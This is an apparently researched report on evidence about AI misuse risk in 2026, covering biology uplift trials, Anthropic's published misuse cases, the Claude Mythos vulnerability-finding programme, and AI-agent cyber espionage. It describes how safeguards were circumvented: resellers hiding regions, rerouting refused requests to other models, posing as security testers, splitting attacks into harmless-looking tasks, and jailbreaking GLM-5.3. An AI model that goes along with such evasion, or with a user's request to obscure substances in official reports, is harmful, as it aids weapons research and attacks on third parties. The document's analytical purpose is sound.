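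Even after its improvement, Opus 5.5 refused more than four in ten harmless questions, whereas Grok 4.7 answered about one in five of the risky ones. The two companies sell similar products to the same public but have made very different choices about which error to accept. BioTIER shows that outsiders can detect a change in safeguards within days, without relying on the developer to announce it. Because it uses a fixed list of prompts, it cannot measure what a determined person might extract over weeks of trying.

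## Biology trials with novices and a misuse case reported in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI applied their biological safeguards without knowing whether their models would help a novice at a laboratory bench. The largest controlled laboratory experiment on this question, held in the summer of 2025, gave some novices an AI model and withheld it from others. Those with AI did no better on the main measure. A year later, Anthropic reported that trained scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

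### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials are designed like randomized trials in medicine. Researchers recruit the kind of people they are worried about and assign them to groups at random. One group gets AI models and the internet, while the control group gets only the internet, since a real attacker would have it too. If people chose their own group, those who picked AI might also be quicker learners or more comfortable with technology, and researchers couldn't tell whether AI or those traits had made the difference.

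In laboratory trials, volunteers do harmless work that requires some of the same skills as making a weapon. The choice of task is always a compromise, because researchers learn more from a closer imitation, but it also teaches participants skills closer to those needed to make a weapon.

Researchers also register their main measure of success before they start, because a team that chose it afterwards could pick a result that arose by chance. An experiment that lasts weeks produces dozens of measurements, and at the usual standard of significance, about one in twenty comparisons with no real effect will appear to show one.

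### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions from late June to late August 2025.

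Active Site assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before learning their group.

Participants were given five tasks. Three core tasks imitated, in order, the steps a laboratory takes to make a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, in this case a harmless one. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

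The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, and the difference was not significant.

The secondary results slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. This difference fell just short of significance, even in a test that looked only for a benefit. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% against 62.5%) and significant, but that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out and was one of several comparisons. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern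 as a positive trend.

The trial had strong protections against bias. Active Site counted dropouts as failures, so neither group's success rate was inflated by leaving them out. It lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial ended because it had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original mark, but it did so before anyone knew which group had done better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the funding. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

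### What the null result can exclude

Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, which is very few for comparing the groups. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better than the other.

Hong and colleagues estimate that the AI group succeeded 0.79 times as often as the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

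Based on pilot simulations, Active Site expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. But the tasks were far harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

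But the trial does rule out the effect its designers had planned for, a rise in completion to 40%. At that rate, about 31 of the 77 people in the AI group should have finished, and only four did. A standard 95% interval for the group's completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%. So the trial supports the claim that nearly all novices with mid-2025 models fail at this work within eight weeks, but it is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

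Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Still, it suggests that any benefit was modest, and it makes a fivefold or tenfold effect hard to believe.

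This modest effect surprised subject experts and forecasters with strong records, who had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that respondents' risk forecasts moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's predictions. Respondents also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift, which suggests they saw laboratory skill as only one of the obstacles.

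It is uncertain how well the result applies to a real attacker, who could face harder or easier conditions than the participants did. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into a single project. A real novice would have to arrange the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks. But participants could not study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, and a determined person might continue for much longer than eight weeks.

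### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many biologists would explain the result by tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing and watching, and some of the evidence fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped.

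Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failing experiment can help a model find the fault. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more did no better at growing cells.

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND published a third explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), after re-examining the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could do at a computer. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials had ordered the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the rest appeared to have failed at the bench work.

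The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 (41%) did. Under the original coding, the figure would have been 21%.

The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, because those who chose correctly were perhaps more capable to begin with. But the reanalysis weakens the idea that better models can't lower the barrier of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 had often given wrong advice, that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and that the newer models handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. Nobody has yet shown that better answers to the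 old questions would help more novices succeed in a laboratory.

### Planning trials and newer models

The newer trials mostly test work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code, either with AI models or with the internet alone. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. AI produced no gain on a test of long virology tasks.

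A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, compares this result with the Active Site trial and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is a fair reading of the two results, but the reanalysis complicates it because the digital part of a laboratory project can determine whether the physical part has any chance of succeeding.

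Amazon ran the largest planning trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 527 people wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 139 of them worked on biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. Some people planned with an unreleased AI model from the start, some with only the internet, and some began with the internet and revised their plan with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing how each had been produced.

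The biology plans showed no material uplift from the model. Graders judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of the biology plans written with it, but their lowest average estimate of the chance that those plans would cause mass casualties was only 2.6%. The radiological plans did show material uplift, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before releasing it more widely.

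Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Anthropic's smaller planning trial of Claude Opus 4 had suggested the opposite of Amazon's result. The two companies tested different models and scored the plans differently, so both results may be right for their respective models.

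The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a November 2026 trial of two newer open models. A few novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's own Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but it also cited its small sample and one extreme result, which are reasons not to draw a firm conclusion in either direction. Because each participant relied entirely on one of the two models, the trial could show which model helped more but was poorly suited to showing whether either was better than the internet. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

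Laboratory trials are slow by comparison. According to METR, Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial's co-author proposes running a large trial about every six months so that companies can check their quicker tests against it. He argues that developers should have safeguards ready beforehand, because building them also takes months. If he is right, the trial's null result does not show that Anthropic and OpenAI acted too early in 2025.

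### The cases Anthropic published

Anthropic published evidence about actual users on 10 September 2026, in a report that gave five examples from biology and also covered cyberattacks and propaganda. The report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), states that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that its platform might have been used to develop biological weapons.

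The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its services, and several had links to state-backed research. In each case they bypassed its regional restrictions, often through resellers who disguised where the traffic came from. Anthropic withheld the users' names, institutions and countries.

In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application implied that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic then found a platform that served dozens of life scientists and could send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The virus research continued, and Claude later helped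 edit the written results.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how a bird virus adapts to mammals. Labels in the data suggested that the research group had the virus. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

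A reseller's customer was able to use one of Anthropic's stronger models, Claude Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistics. The application proposed to study how a family of viruses disables the body's defences. The classifiers did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

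The last two cases concerned toxins, which can be made into medicines or poisons. The classifiers hardly interfered because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. One of the researchers told Claude to be vague about the identity of the substances in official progress reports.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked the original request in one of the five cases, pushed the work onto weaker models in another, and largely let the other three proceed until Anthropic found and banned the accounts. News headlines made the episode sound more decisive than it was. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* and McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, both put the blocking first.

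### What the scientists intended

Anthropic wrote of these scientists that "we do not assert that they intended harm". Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help people recognise a threat early or design a vaccine, but the same experiments could also produce the threat. Anthropic became suspicious because of the combination of the research topic, the institution and the concealment.

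The concealment is the weakest of these pieces of evidence, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide that fact to use Claude at all, even for harmless work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The request to keep substances vague is harder to explain innocently, though a researcher might also make it to protect unpublished work.

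Anthropic pointed out that even the people doing the research may not know its real purpose. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. This possibility makes suspicion very hard to disprove, because even a scientist's sincere denial is weak evidence. Governments with other sources of intelligence are better placed to judge, and Anthropic said it had shared findings with authorities.

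The New York Times wrote that, of all the threats in the report, "none may be as worrisome as the biological research cases". In the Associated Press article *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation two days earlier over concerns that AI companies were not acting responsibly. Neither fact makes the cases untrue, but the only public account comes from the company, which left out the details that outside biologists would need to check its interpretation.

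These cases therefore show that scientists doing potentially dangerous research wanted Claude's help and made an effort to get it, but they are not clear evidence of attempted use. Anthropic said the cases did not show an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

### Why experts are a different problem

The 2025 thresholds concern novices, but the scientists in Anthropic's report are already trained, and some have laboratories and live viruses. They have passed most of the obstacles that stopped the Active Site novices, so we can learn little about them from a trial in which novices fail.

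Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may also get more out of the same model, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. A virologist might need only a minute to dismiss bad advice that would delay a novice for weeks. The counterargument is that experts need the help less. A virologist could have written that grant application without Claude, which mainly made the work faster. Uplift for a novice means being able to do something at all, but for an expert it may mean running three projects in the time that one used to take, which a pass mark on a single task would not measure.

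A filter can block the steps for making a known weapon without hindering much science, since few people have a good reason to ask for them, but blocking help with original research would also shut out biologists who work on vaccines and medicines. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has verified. That would make access harder for the scientists in these five cases, though the first platform was already sending refused questions to a more permissive model.

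Measuring how much AI helps experts will be harder than the novice trials were. METR's author expects difficulty recruiting expert teams and defining success when the research is new. Active Site could check its novices' work against a known result, and it chose tasks that were harmless even if everyone succeeded. Researchers testing experts on original work would have no known result to check against, and they would need to make sure beforehand that success would not be dangerous.

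## Software flaws found by Claude Mythos in 2026

A model's ability to find software flaws is easier to test than its ability to help with biological weapons, because anyone can open a file that is supposed to crash a program and see whether it does. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws that the company would not release it to the public. By November, Anthropic's models had identified almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and the software's maintainers had fixed 629 of them.

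### From flaw to installed fix

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make a program do things its owner would not allow, such as crash or give away files. An exploit is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had no chance to fix it.

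Protecting users from a zero-day takes five steps.

1. Finding: someone reads the code and spots a mistake, or feeds the program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes, a method called fuzzing.
2. Confirming: a second person reproduces the problem, since many reports are wrong, and rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical.
3. Reporting: the finder tells the maintainers privately. By convention, the details stay secret for 90 days after discovery, or until about 45 days after a fix comes out if the maintainers are quick.
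4. Patching: the maintainers write a correction, test it and publish it.
5. Installing: users update their copies. Those who have not updated remain exposed, and attackers can now study the patch to work out what it repairs.

AI has sped up the first step far more than the others.

In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones, and the developers fixed it before the affected version came out. In 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real ones.

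Early in 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox. It found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it had fixed in all of 2025.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It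 expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search method. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model looked for possible mistakes in the code and ran the program to test whether they were real. It then reported either a flaw, with a demonstration, or no flaw. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files that the model had ranked as most likely to contain mistakes. Another copy then reviewed each report and filtered out trivial problems.

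Some of the flaws were decades old. The oldest was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services rely on. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and uses the number 65,535 to mark places that belong to no slice. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so nobody had noticed that in a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice would get the same number as the marker. The program would then write data in the wrong place and crash. Automated tests had run that line of code five million times without catching the mistake.

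Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000. The runs produced a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Opus 4.6 could already find flaws, but it was poor at turning them into exploits. Given known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way of taking over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently rather than from training specifically for this, much as *AI 2027* had imagined for its fictional company's models.

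Even so, most attempts fell well short of taking control of the software. In a test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and gained complete control ten times. It found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines separate, but could not build a working exploit for it. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would also be hard to exploit.

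### From 6,202 possible flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic published its first detailed results on 22 May. Its about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, but most of the details were still secret. Anthropic gave much more detailed figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
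| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Those that proved real | 1,587 |
| Those that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| High or critical flaws patched | 75 |

For every 100 flaws that the model rated high or critical, people had checked about 28 and found 26 to be real, 18 of which they also rated high or critical. Maintainers had heard about roughly nine of the 100 and had patched one.

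Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. The last two rows of the table do not follow strictly from the rows above because Anthropic sent 1,129 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them straight away. The 530 includes 175 of these reports that only the model had rated high or critical.

The Hacker News (2026) reported 1,726 confirmed flaws instead of 1,587. It may have taken the larger number from Anthropic's dashboard, which counted flaws of every severity.

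Anthropic also projected that the 6,202 would eventually yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws, by applying the 62.4% pass rate of the checked reports. The projection is reasonable only if the unchecked reports are as likely to pass as the checked ones. If the firms received the most convincing reports first, the final number will be lower.

### Repair becomes the limit

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many maintainers were still early in the 90-day period. Some had probably made fixes that Anthropic missed because they weren't announced. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly by the many worthless AI-generated bug reports they received from other people, and several had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably excludes flaws that were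 still unpatched.

The backlog grew after the 90 days had passed, whereas it should have shrunk if the first reason were the main one. Alan Coopersmith copied the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and Anthropic published new totals on 2 November.

| Flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
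| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and its count of patches by about three. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports, so most of them knew about the flaws. The backlog somewhat overstates the danger, because it includes mistaken reports and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, for example because attackers can seldom reach the code.

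People were also a bottleneck before the patching stage. By November, Anthropic's models had listed 37,966 possible flaws, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. The firms confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings to maintainers after this review, a delay it blamed on limited capacity. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 without the firms' review. Maintainers hear about possible flaws sooner this way, but they have to work out for themselves whether each one is real.

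Organisations that own their code and pay people to maintain it have fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's code and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it with an ordinary public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could approve repairs themselves, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project must usually persuade a busy volunteer to look at it. Patching is therefore slowest for shared code that many companies use but few help fund.

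Waiting also gives someone else time to find the same flaw. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. In those cases the other finder was evidently a maintainer or someone helping them.

### Doubts about the numbers

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and has followed Glasswing since its launch. In April the firm searched public vulnerability records and found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which mentioned Glasswing. Anthropic was claiming thousands of flaws at the time. In June the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking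 people to trust it instead of releasing details.

To address the problem of trust, Anthropic keeps a public ledger. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. When Anthropic later reveals the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. This proves that Anthropic had written up the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is serious.

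Late in the summer, Garrity found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. VulnCheck had noticed a similar gap in June, when the ledger showed 27 fixed flaws although Anthropic had announced 88 security advisories. Delay may explain part of this, since Anthropic updated the ledger only in occasional batches. But in November Anthropic also lowered three of its totals, including the number of reported flaws. Many of the reports had been duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The correction suggests that the early counts were imprecise and that patches deserve more weight than reports.

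The sceptics' best evidence concerns the model's severity ratings. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that expert contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But in the larger May sample, of the 1,587 real flaws that the model had rated high or critical, checkers kept only 69% in those categories. Garrity then looked at flaws that both the model and maintainers had rated. The model had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. These are three different samples, but the model's ratings held up worst against those of the maintainers, who knew the software best. A maintainer can often tell that an attacker would never reach the faulty code, whereas the model may detect only that the code is faulty.

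The rate of false alarms also depends on who is judging. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed by November, but Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported the flaw or the maintainers do not intend to fix it. The false alarm rate was much higher for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Garrity recounts that the developer Daniel Stenberg received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings from one project are too few to outweigh a review of thousands, but they show what a maintainer may face.

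Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers of flaws, since it sells both the model and security tools built on its models. Some of its critics also have products to sell. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its own AI agents had beaten Mythos in several tests. Anthropic had already conceded that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If Aisle is right, Mythos was less special than Anthropic suggested, but maintainers have a bigger problem, because many more people can find flaws in their code.

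The most persuasive replies come from outside Anthropic. Maintainers have little reason to patch flaws that don't exist, and Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws in the Firefox version it tested with Mythos Preview as in the one it tested with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both better models and Mozilla's improved methods for steering them and filtering out bad reports. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

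Garrity considers AI a valuable tool for finding flaws and objects mainly to how Anthropic counted them. On the evidence so far, Mythos Preview found large numbers of real flaws, but the code's maintainers would probably agree with only around half of its high or critical ratings.

### Patches as clues for attackers

A software patch reveals the flaw it fixes, which attackers can then exploit on any computer that has not installed the patch. Security researchers call the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap. Attackers used to need scarce expertise to work backwards from a patch to an exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them. It did the same with eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

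Those tests used a model that few people could get. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar test with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* describes how they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information an outsider could have had on the day of each Firefox release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

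GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers told the model that it was doing a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

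Several details make this less alarming. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would have paid far more than $1,000 for the first success, though not for later ones. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which they reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The researchers spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser without achieving a successful attack.

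The patch gap makes the repair problem worse, because every patch may endanger users who are slow to install it. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, but Ament and colleagues needed less than two days. They advise developers to keep repairs private until they can ship them.

### How long the head start lasted

Project Glasswing was meant to gain time, so its value depends on how soon others got comparable models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, four months after Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

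The delay achieved little. At the end of September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and gains from the comparison, but Epoch AI's researchers had no trouble with refusals from GLM-5.3 either.

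In Z.ai's results, its model GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding software flaws but much lower at exploiting them (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai also published its own ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, giving maintainers a second queue of AI findings.

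Three organisations have tried to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

- In July, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For most of 2025 it had been six to ten months.
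- On 16 October, Epoch AI published the estimate by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's combined cybersecurity score, matched the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The groups used different tests and mostly different models, so Epoch AI's higher figure does not mean that the gap widened between July and October. All three results suggest a lag of roughly half a year. A company such as Mozilla can repair much of its own code in that time, but the open-source projects had not caught up. Anthropic's dashboard showed only 421 patched flaws in those projects at the end of August, about when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

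Opinions on the original restriction divided along these lines. On launch day, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. The newsletter Risky Business, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that governments no longer expected to keep such abilities away from attackers. Both views can be right, since a delay of some months is useful even if attackers were always going to get these abilities eventually.

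American companies have also widened access. In June, OpenAI made its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and the model beat Mythos 5 on key tests. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. These levels include access to Anthropic's newest models with fewer of the filters that block cybersecurity requests.

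### The rush to patch and the November outages

By late October, people were talking of a "Black October" after a run of critical flaws came to light, including in the software-development platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) described an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities that would take a long time to level off. The Wall Street Journal had reported that emergency response teams were under strain, which Lambert read as a sign that the system was working. With more reports, defenders know about more flaws but must also install more patches in a hurry.

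Hurried patches can cause outages. In November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide, a communications fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded US flights for hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had technical problems. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

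Many people online suspected AI anyway. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe an indirect link, in which AI tools find flaws, organisations rush to fix them before hackers exploit them, and the fixes cause new faults. This is a plausible explanation for the outages as a group, but large outages also happened before AI could find flaws in bulk, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure. The NSA's outage is the clearest case, because the US director of national intelligence attributed it to patching of this kind. If that is correct, flaws found by AI led to the disruption of an intelligence agency without an attack.

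## Cyberattacks carried out with AI agents

Besides finding a flaw, a cyberattacker has to choose a target, map its network, break in, move from machine to machine and work out which files are worth stealing. Skilled people used to do much of this by hand. In 2025 and 2026, attackers began giving the work to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

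### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts, and made the case public in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

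People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as whether to move from scouting to attack and which data to take. Claude surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, sorted the stolen data by intelligence value and kept notes so that another operator could take over. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

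Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The attackers got round this by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The campaign went on long enough for Anthropic's monitoring to detect it.

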